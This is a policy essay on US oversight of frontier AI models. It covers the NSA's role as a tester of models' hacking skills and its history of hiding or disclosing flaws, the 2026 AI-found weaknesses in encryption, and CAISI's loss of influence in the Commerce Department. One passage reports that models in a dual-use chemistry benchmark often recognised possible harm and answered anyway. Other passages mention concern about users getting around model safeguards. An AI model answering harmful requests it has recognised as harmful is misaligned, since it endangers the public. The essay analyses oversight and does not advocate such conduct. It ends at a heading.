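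NASA's approach suits businesses that use AI agents better than companies that train them. A hospital or bank could report that an agent had deleted files or made an unauthorized payment, and the report would still be useful after an analyst removed the organization's name. With thousands of such reports, analysts could find patterns that no single business would notice. But a frontier developer might report only a few serious incidents a year, too few for analysts to rely on patterns instead of verifying individual reports, so somebody would have to check each one.

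An independent investigator could do that, and it would not need to hide the company's name. It could also examine whether a government tester had missed a warning, as the NTSB did with the FAA and the 787. Of the three remedies, this one probably transfers best to AI, though it would need legal power to obtain a developer's records. It would also struggle to avoid relying on the developer's experts, since few outsiders would understand an unreleased model. Like the NTSB, it would usually investigate only after harm had occurred.

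Rewriting an agency's mission is the easiest remedy to copy, but the FAA's record suggests it is also the least likely to change much by itself. If Congress told CAISI to put safety first but left its budget and superiors unchanged, its staff would have a better argument in a dispute but no more power to win it.

The MAX offers a more useful lesson than the NASA system for evaluations done before a model's release. Developers run most tests on their own models, and any of them could have a result like Boeing's 10-second test. A government tester that sees only what a developer chooses to show might never ask about it. Lawmakers could follow the 2020 aviation law and require developers to disclose certain kinds of dangerous results whether or not anyone asks. They would have to define those results carefully, because AI has no equivalent of the four-second standard that made Boeing's test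 clearly worrying.

AI oversight may also come to rely on delegation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. (Clark works at Anthropic.) Governments would set the results they want, such as a low rate of accidents, and audit whether the private regulators achieve them. The regulators would be separate firms, so an AI company could not demote or dismiss their staff as Boeing could its representatives. But the company would still choose which firm to pay, and might prefer one that asks fewer questions. Hadfield and Clark expect government licensing and audits to prevent this, so the government would still need enough experts of its own to recognize a bad inspection.

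## The National Security Agency as tester of frontier models

In June 2026, President Trump chose the National Security Agency (NSA) to judge how well frontier models can hack. NASA was a safe place to send reports of pilots' mistakes because it had no other use for them, but the NSA has another use for almost everything it might learn. If a model finds flaws in software or in the mathematics of encryption, the agency has to warn the people whose networks it protects, but its codebreakers would like to use those flaws. The NSA has faced this choice since the 1970s, and several of its decisions have become public.

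### An agency that breaks codes and makes them

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 as part of the Defense Department. Most of its work is signals intelligence, which means intercepting foreign communications and decrypting them where possible. It also protects "national security systems", the networks that carry classified information or that the armed forces depend on, and decides which encryption they may use.

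The NSA's two jobs, reading foreign communications and protecting American ones, rarely conflicted when the Soviet and American armies used different cipher machines. Today a foreign ministry, an American hospital and a Pentagon contractor may all encrypt their messages with the same algorithm. A weakness that lets the NSA read the ministry's messages also exposes the hospital's. If the agency gets the weakness fixed, it can no longer use it to read the ministry's messages.

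The NSA merged its spying and protective directorates in 2016, then set up a new directorate for cybersecurity in 2019. Both the spying and protective sides still answer to one director, who since 2010 has also led Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The agency opened an office for AI security in 2023. That office, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined October's guidance on AI incidents, according to an NSA press release (2026).

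### What the agency did with earlier weaknesses

In the mid-1970s the government wanted a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could use. IBM designed one, the NSA reviewed it, and it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM's researchers had discovered an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that compares the encrypted versions of slightly different messages, and they arranged the cipher's internal tables to resist it. The NSA already knew about the attack, and IBM kept it secret after talking to the agency. When academics rediscovered the attack around 1990, they found that DES withstood it surprisingly well.

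But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key. According to the agency's internal history, it wanted to cut IBM's 64-bit key to 48 bits and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many to try as a 64-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent under $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had helped protect DES against a clever attack that other governments might discover, while leaving it open to a search of every key, which few besides the NSA could have afforded in the 1970s.

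The agency's defenders have no similar excuse for Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers that secret keys depend on. The NSA promoted it, and the standards institute NIST approved it as one of four methods in 2006. It relied on two published constants, and the NSA never explained how it had chosen them. In 2007 two Microsoft employees showed that whoever chose the constants could know a secret number connecting them. Anyone with that number could predict all later output, including other people's keys, from about 32 bytes of earlier output.

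NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard until after 2013, when newspapers reported on documents, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that pointed to a deliberate back door. By then somebody else had used the same design. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of the Dual_EC constants. NSA officials use the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses that they think only their agency can exploit. Dual_EC seemed to fit that description, but it also gave the intruder a ready-made back door.

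EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited an ordinary flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. The NSA used it for years to break into foreign computers and told Microsoft about the flaw only after somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch, so earlier disclosure would have helped mainly by giving them more time to do so.

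In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw it had found in how Windows checked digital certificates, instead of keeping it secret for use in spying. An attacker could have used the flaw to disguise malicious software as a trusted company's product. For the first time, the NSA also let Microsoft publicly credit it with the discovery.

These cases can't establish a success rate, because the public learns about a flaw only when the agency discloses it, loses it or has it exposed by a leak. They do show that the agency can put defense first, and that it has overestimated how long it would be the only one to know about a weakness. AI makes that mistake more likely because a model may find the same weakness at any time.

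### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

An *equities process* is a government's formal procedure for deciding whether to keep a security flaw secret for its own use or disclose it for repair. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, brought the American process to public attention in 2014. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Bloomberg reported the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and used it. Bloomberg cited two anonymous sources, and the NSA denied the report.

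The White House published the rules in 2017. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to the NSA, which serves as the secretariat. The NSA notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to object to the proposed decision. If their experts can't agree, a board votes. Ten departments and agencies have seats, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Pentagon. They are supposed to weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it could produce, and what would happen to American companies if the secret got out. The board reviews every year any flaw it decides to keep secret.

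The government has released few numbers. It reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it did not report how many it kept secret.

Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The rules concern weaknesses in information systems, and no manufacturer can fix a theorem about a cipher. The rules also allow for agreements with private companies that restrict what the government may disclose, and an AI developer might give the NSA its findings under such an agreement. Because the process is a presidential policy, a president can change it without asking Congress.

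In December 2013, the five-member review group on intelligence that President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks went further, advising him to make the NSA a foreign intelligence agency only and to turn its protective directorate into a separate agency. The group also recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, and that the government use newly found software flaws for intelligence only rarely, briefly and after senior review. Obama left the NSA and Cyber Command under one officer, and the 2016 merger moved the NSA's protective staff closer to its intelligence staff. Even under the group's plan, the new agency would have stayed in the Defense Department, so it and the NSA would have shared a boss, as the two offshore oil bureaus did after 2011.

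### What Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA

The secretaries of the Treasury, defense and homeland security had until August 1, 2026, to carry out section 3 of Trump's order. The defense secretary was to act through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary through the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The three secretaries had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the testing office CAISI, but Commerce did not share the lead.

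Their first task was to set the classified benchmark and threshold for covered frontier models. Before designating a model, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. None of the three can veto the decision, and CAISI has no guaranteed say in it because Commerce is not consulted. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

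The officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days of early access on terms that must protect the developer's intellectual property, and work with the government to choose which partners also get early access. A bank or power company with early access can search its own systems for flaws before criminals have a similar tool, while organizations that aren't chosen have to wait.

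Section 3's ban on mandatory licensing limits only what the order itself authorizes. Another section of the text on the White House website preserves agencies' existing powers, such as Commerce's control over exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If the NSA used a model in a way the developer had not agreed to, the developer could sue only under a contract or another law.

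Section 2 of Trump's order gives the NSA a second source of information by directing the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily pool their searches for software flaws there, and the clearinghouse checks the flaws and decides which to fix first. The NSA may therefore learn of many flaws before anyone has fixed them. The order requires limits on how the government uses the models, but none on what the NSA does with flaws from the clearinghouse, and it doesn't mention the equities process.

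The framework is unpublished, so its limits on use could be strict or minimal. These limits matter more because the NSA wants access to "all" AI models partly for its own work. An agency can sensibly want both to test and to use every model, but a rule about use will be hard to enforce if the same staff hold the same copy for both purposes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the NSA was seeking developers' cooperation, its parent department, the Pentagon, was fighting one of them, Anthropic, in court. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one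 on September 25, 2026, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

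The NSA's director reports to the defense secretary, who is Anthropic's opponent in this case. Nothing public suggests that the dispute has affected how the agency judges Anthropic's models. Still, Anthropic has good reason to worry about what it volunteers to the agency. A frank account of how the company can change a model's behavior might help the testers, but the Pentagon's lawyers could use it as further evidence that the company is a risk.

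Yet Anthropic did report its encryption findings to the government. It may have trusted the people it dealt with or seen no responsible alternative. The case is also unusual, because a company that hid weaknesses threatening the whole internet would take an enormous risk if they came to light. The dispute might do more to discourage smaller disclosures, such as a researcher's early suspicion about a model.

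### The encryption discoveries of late 2026

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if others are listening. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used system, uses the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem and need much shorter keys than RSA. The best published attack on a good 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years on a computer performing a billion billion steps a second.

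Cryptographers call a system broken when somebody finds a substantially faster attack, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count, though it would take the same computer about 40,000 years. An attack with 2⁸⁰ steps would take two weeks. "Broken" can therefore describe either a theoretical worry or an emergency, and this ambiguity caused much of the confusion in December.

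**Summer to November.** The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the leading AI companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article doesn't name its sources.

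The New York Times reported on December 3, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the request to some weeks earlier, before rumors spread online. The agency also wanted the companies to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei attributes a similar request to the administration and could not establish whether every company complied. Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed the request.

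On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. One paper described an attack that was faster in theory but useless at the key sizes people use. The government issued its warning two days later, so many people assumed the papers had caused it. An unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning was about a different discovery, and the companies later confirmed this.

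On December 2, the NSA announced in a press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (press release quoted in Schneier 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office the same day, it said the advances were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

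Both statements could be true. An expensive attack that a foreign government could run against a few chosen messages would be a serious threat to classified networks but not to most people's email, and the press release mainly addressed operators of those networks. But a reader could not tell whether the agencies had chosen their words for different audiences or disagreed about the danger.

The NSA's guidance revealed more than either statement. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of older systems, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The agency did not describe the listed methods as broken, and none of them had its approval for national security systems anyway. But Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption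 software, inferred from the list that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.

NIST, Google and Mozilla all made announcements on December 3 and 4. NIST (2026), which sets encryption standards for unclassified use, published a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and urging organizations to move to them faster. Soghoian points out that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, records that Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, the best-known 256-bit curve.

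The clearest confirmation from a named official came from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told the Financial Times that there had been a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He also saw no immediate danger. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency and a close partner of the NSA, though HeadTopics calls his confirmation independent.

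On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly confirmed their discoveries in a joint statement. They said they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them "promptly" to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. But both companies moved up the upgrade of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. A June executive order on encryption had given federal agencies until 2030 to start using post-quantum keys on their most important systems, so companies that know the details are moving about three years faster than the government had planned.

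The companies did not mention a request to pause, but they wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a view they credited to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took this statement as a sign that the companies were still running such tests.

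Axios made a larger claim the next day. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't say which models were rejected, by whom or under what law. He may partly be referring to a case that is already public, in which the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. If there were other cases, the ban on licensing in section 3 did little to protect those developers. A company may treat a voluntary request from the government as an order when the government can also block its exports or cancel its contracts.

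### Time for repair, or an advantage for codebreakers?

Secrecy can protect the public when a flaw takes a long time to fix. A software company can often repair a program in days, but replacing encryption means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and factory equipment that may stay in use for decades. Publishing the method of attack now would help criminals and hostile governments long before most users were safe. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, and a small team is easier to guard than a large one. He adds that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which suggests the agency wasn't trying to preserve a secret.

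This reasoning supports hiding the method better than it supports hiding the existence of a weakness. People can start replacing their encryption without knowing how the attack works, as they did after December 2. The cryptographer Michele Mosca offers a rule for judging the harm from delay. If the years that data must stay secret plus the years that the replacement will take add up to more than the years until somebody can break the old encryption, some secrets will get out. For example, if a hospital needs three years to upgrade and its medical records must stay private for ten years, those records are at risk from any attack that arrives within 13 years.

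If the government learned of the problem in August and warned the public in December, it may have delayed the start of such upgrades by four months. That delay is short compared with 13 years, but adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later, and everything they copied in those months stays vulnerable. However, even a vague warning alerts rivals that there is something to find. It can also cause panic, and Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade will bring down important systems.

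The less charitable explanation is that the NSA wanted to keep reading other people's messages. Wang (2026) suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the agency has been able to attack 256-bit curves for a decade. In 2015 it removed P-256 from the algorithms it approved for classified information, but kept a larger curve and large RSA keys. Its December guidance returned to the 2015 list. On this theory, the agency spoke up only because AI companies had also found the weakness and it could no longer keep the secret.

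Wang presents this as a suspicion, and the evidence for it is weak. A cautious agency would prefer larger keys whether or not it knew of an attack, and in 2015 the NSA said it was changing its policy to prepare for quantum computers. The 2015 list was also the obvious fallback, since it was the agency's last before it switched to post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts slightly against Wang, though he may have meant new to the public. But the history of DES makes the idea harder to dismiss altogether, since the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis at least 15 years before academics published it.

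The December warning doesn't show whether the NSA put defense or codebreaking first, because either priority would have led to it. An agency that cared only about defense would have warned people once it understood the danger, and one that cared only about codebreaking would have done so once two companies had separately found the weakness, since a third discoverer was then likely to follow and American networks would be exposed. The reported request to pause is also consistent with both priorities, because a pause would have slowed the spread of a dangerous method and given the NSA an early look at whatever the companies found next.

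Some records could tell the two explanations apart:

| Record | What it would show if secrecy served repair | What it would show if secrecy served codebreaking |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's own research on the same weakness | No knowledge before the companies' reports | Knowledge of the weakness years earlier |
| Who received the companies' findings | Staff who protect networks, with codebreakers only checking the mathematics | Codebreakers who went on to build a tool |
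| When NIST and browser makers learned of the problem | Soon after the companies' reports | Just before the public warning |
| The terms of the reported pause | An end date and a plan for repairs | No end date, while the NSA continued the same research |

The public has none of these. Congress's intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general could ask for the agency's files. The companies know when they made their discoveries and when they reported them, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They may have a good reason, since a timeline could help a rival judge how hard the work is, but it would also help outsiders work out how long the government waited.

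Outside experts who know more have reasons to stay quiet. Soghoian understands that those with access have promised secrecy, and that anyone who broke the promise would risk being shut out of the most important event in their field. The NSA would not have to threaten anyone to keep them quiet. When an agency and a few companies control who may see a discovery, the people best able to criticize their decisions have the most to lose by speaking out.

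The evidence so far fits repair somewhat better. The warning came within months, it pointed users toward stronger encryption, and the companies that know the details endorsed it. But this evidence supports that reading only for the decision to warn in December. It doesn't show that the NSA didn't know about the weakness beforehand, or that its codebreakers didn't use it in the meantime.

### Does only the NSA have the skill?

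VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack leading models in tests and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. The claim is more convincing for encryption than for testing models. The agency describes itself as the country's largest employer of mathematicians, and the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows that experience in breaking codes can make a public cipher stronger. Some of what a tester needs to know about foreign hackers is also classified.

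Even in encryption, though, the NSA has no monopoly on expertise. NIST chose its post-quantum standards through a multi-year competition in which academics from many countries publicly attacked each other's proposals. Because Anthropic released its lattice papers, an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, was able to assess them the same day. Outsiders had no access to the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI shared privately, so their silence about those discoveries isn't evidence that they lacked the skill to assess them.

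The claim is weaker for testing AI models, because CAISI, a small civilian office, already examines unreleased ones. At its present size, CAISI would struggle to repeat the NSA's classified work, and it has stopped publishing reports on its tests. But its size depends on its funding, which Congress could change.

Dual_EC shows what can happen when one agency has most of the expertise. NIST had legal authority over the standard, but it deferred to the NSA on the mathematics and kept the method for years after outsiders had shown how a back door could work. After the scandal, independent advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice. Likewise, the fewer people outside the NSA who can test frontier models, the harder it is for anyone to notice when the agency's advice serves its other mission.

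Technical skill also matters less for some decisions than for others. Judging whether an attack on an elliptic curve takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps or 2⁸⁰ requires expert mathematicians, and the NSA may well have the best. Deciding whether to tell hospitals about the attack in August or in December requires weighing their patients' privacy against the intelligence that the government might lose. The NSA knows a great deal about the intelligence but has no special knowledge of how the delay would harm a hospital.

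## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the Commerce Department

CAISI also tests unreleased models, but its parent, the Commerce Department, deals with business rather than espionage. The department helps American companies grow and sell abroad, and it can also forbid them to export. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors, deleted an announcement at the White House's request and stopped publishing reports on its tests, and the department made a developer withdraw two models. Most of the pressure came from outside Commerce, so the conflict between promoting AI and testing it may not be the main explanation.

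### From safety institute to industry's point of contact

The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, reports that the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and that it and its British counterpart later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

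President Trump's appointees kept the office but renamed it. In May 2025 they planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before (Axios, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). The name they announced in June left out "safety". The office would stay within the standards institute NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, according to NIST (2025).

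Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the idea at an awards ceremony a few days earlier. He said people wanted a place to find out whether anyone had checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The office kept its testing work. That work can conflict with its role as a point of contact, which depends on companies coming back, because a tester sometimes has to tell companies things that make them less willing to return.

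### A host that sets standards, promotes exports and restricts them

MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works with NIST, describes NIST's mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement, standards and technology. According to NIST, CAISI has to look for dangers in AI, but it also has to assess how American AI compares with foreign AI and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. NIST's AI standards are voluntary, so it has little experience of forcing companies to do anything.

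The rest of the department has a more direct interest in sales. In March 2026 its trade administration opened a National AI Center in San Francisco, which introduces American AI companies to foreign buyers. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July the center was also trying to connect those companies with federal agencies. Commerce's chief technology officer suggested that the center could evaluate products for those agencies too. Commerce would then be evaluating AI products in an office that promotes their sale, while a separate office tests AI models for dangers.

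Commerce also administers export controls, so a single test result from CAISI could interest several parts of the department. Trade staff could reassure buyers by citing a finding that an American model was safe, while export officials could justify a ban if the model was found to be dangerous.

### Five agreements and a partly borrowed budget

CAISI has agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release and allow some of the work to be done in classified settings. NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part and that a task force of experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

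But a developer can decline to take part. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor other federal officials have any legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities.

Some reports put CAISI's 2026 funding at $10 million and others at about $15 million because, according to Transformer, only some include a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for that year, and CAISI has another $10 million on loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so about a third of its 2026 funding was borrowed.

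### A director removed after four days

There are three plausible explanations for CAISI's troubles in 2026. If Commerce's mission to promote industry was the cause, the evidence should show Commerce officials holding CAISI back, especially when its work threatened sales. If the White House was asserting political control, the evidence should show the president's staff giving the orders, regardless of CAISI's test results. If security officials were competing for CAISI's work, the evidence should show that they gained from its losses.

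Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as CAISI's director in April, and the White House forced him out four days later. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that many people believe this explanation.

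The evidence points to White House control. Nothing suggests that Commerce wanted Burns gone to protect sales, or that a security agency gained from his departure. Anthropic's rivals might have had a legitimate reason to object to him, because CAISI's director sees their unreleased models and he had recently worked at Anthropic. But none of these accounts gives that as the reason, and he could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic.

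His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Commerce gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman then became acting director. He also heads NIST, as ABC News notes without naming him, so he now runs both CAISI and the agency that houses it. If CAISI's staff want to publish something that would cause trouble for NIST, they no longer have a separate director to argue for them.

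### The deleted announcement and the halted reports

On May 5 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it removed the announcement, although a copy survives on a press-release site. According to Gold, the White House had said the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff were not given this reason.

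At the time, officials were fighting over who should test frontier models. The Next Web describes a draft order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate, and a rival proposal from the Office of the National Cyber Director for a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Trump cancelled the signing of the draft on May 21, saying it might weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on June 2 assigned classified testing to the NSA.

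White House control and rivalry explain the deletion better than Commerce's mission does. The announcement was good publicity for the department, and Commerce officials wanted to keep the testing. But the announcement also described CAISI as industry's main contact for testing just as others were trying to take that role. The White House may have wanted only to avoid confusing companies before the order came out, but then it would have had little reason to keep that explanation from CAISI's staff.

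The events of June offer stronger evidence of rivalry. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new order. CAISI kept testing but shared the results only within the government. Hindustan Times reports that some officials took the halt in publication as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together.

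Pausing publication can be sensible, since a report on how well a model hacks may help attackers, and the government had not yet settled what it would keep secret. But according to Gold, officials also kept CAISI out of meetings with other agencies, which the risk of a public leak can't explain. If the aim was to make testing more secure, those meetings should have included CAISI's staff, who had already tested dozens of models.

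The desire to promote AI did contribute to these disputes, but it came mostly from the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing would slow the release of new models no matter who did the testing. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would therefore not have protected it from his objections.

### The export ban on Anthropic's models

In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking. The company later released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for general use. On June 12, by Conner's account, the Commerce Department restricted both Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Only citizens could use them, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether, presumably because it could not easily check every customer's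 citizenship. The models returned on July 1.

Gold reports that the government worried users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the government's response overblown and said it had no basis in technical facts. Financial Express connects the ban to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Both explanations could be true, since officials who already distrusted the company may have been more willing to believe the worst about its models.

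CAISI was well placed to judge who was right about the safeguards. It seems to have tested one of the models only days before the ban, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision. It attributes the ban to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence, although he formally headed the department that imposed the ban. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

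Commerce's mission to promote industry can't have been the main reason for taking two leading American products off the market, because it would have been a reason to keep them there. Commerce is also responsible for export control, which took priority in this case. Security concerns clearly mattered too, but according to the available accounts, the White House made the decision and Commerce carried it out.

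The episode also weakens one argument for combining missions, which is that a department that both tests and restricts models should find it easier to base its restrictions on its tests. CAISI and the export officials already answered to the same secretary, and this seems to have made little difference. Transformer found that CAISI also had a marginal role in the White House's decision to ask OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved.

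Transformer relies partly on other news reports and unnamed sources, and CAISI's advice may have had more influence in private. If CAISI had been able to publish its results, outsiders could have compared them with the government's reasons for the ban.

### Has CAISI started publishing again?

CAISI partly resumed publishing, but its model assessments apparently soon stopped. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a Chinese model, came out on July 17, nine days after CAISI finished the assessment. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute on another Chinese model, followed on July 23. As of December 5, NIST's list of AI news showed no later assessment, but the list leaves out the GLM-5.2 report, so it may also be missing a later one.

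CAISI has continued to publish guidance. In October it joined two security agencies in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). In November it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), where "uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The Associated Press's November report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research was therefore right about recent tests of models, but not about everything the office does.

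The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the June order. They didn't finish the testing framework until August, but both reports came out in July. Either the halt never covered Chinese models or somebody made an exception for them.

Since it was renamed in 2025, CAISI has published at least five assessments of individual models, and these five all examined Chinese models. The first was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, followed by *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* in November 2025. A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in 2026, and two more reports followed in July. The reports include American models mainly for comparison.

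The Kimi K3 report shows what readers miss as a result. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models were able to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The models best at hacking were American, but the report doesn't name the leading models in the network test. CAISI had switched off their safeguards for the tests. Lutnick publicized the report as proof that the United States was still ahead.

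This is the best evidence that Commerce's mission affects what the public learns. A report that a Chinese model is weaker or less secure helps American companies sell their own models, while a report on how to get around an American model's safeguards would hurt those sales. Publishing some results and keeping others private was enough to make CAISI's publications favor American industry, even if every published result was accurate.

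The pattern has other explanations. The Chinese developers had already released their models, so CAISI could test them without promising confidentiality, and its official tasks include assessing foreign systems. American developers may also fix problems faster if they hear about them privately. But confidentiality can't fully explain the pattern, because an old NIST news list shows that the AI Safety Institute publicly announced a joint test before a model's release. CAISI could do the same for an American model once its developer had fixed the flaws and put the model on sale.

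Commerce's mission also doesn't explain an omission that Khanna noticed. The DeepSeek evaluation had covered censorship, but CAISI's latest assessments contained nothing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). A department that only wanted to make Chinese products look bad would have kept reporting on censorship.

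Partners can sometimes publish what CAISI doesn't. In October, Scale AI released a test it had developed with CAISI, along with results for about 30 frontier models. The test has 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often identified the possible harm and answered anyway. The public learns something about frontier models in general from these results, but much less than it would from a report on a particular model.

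### An earlier study that NIST kept back

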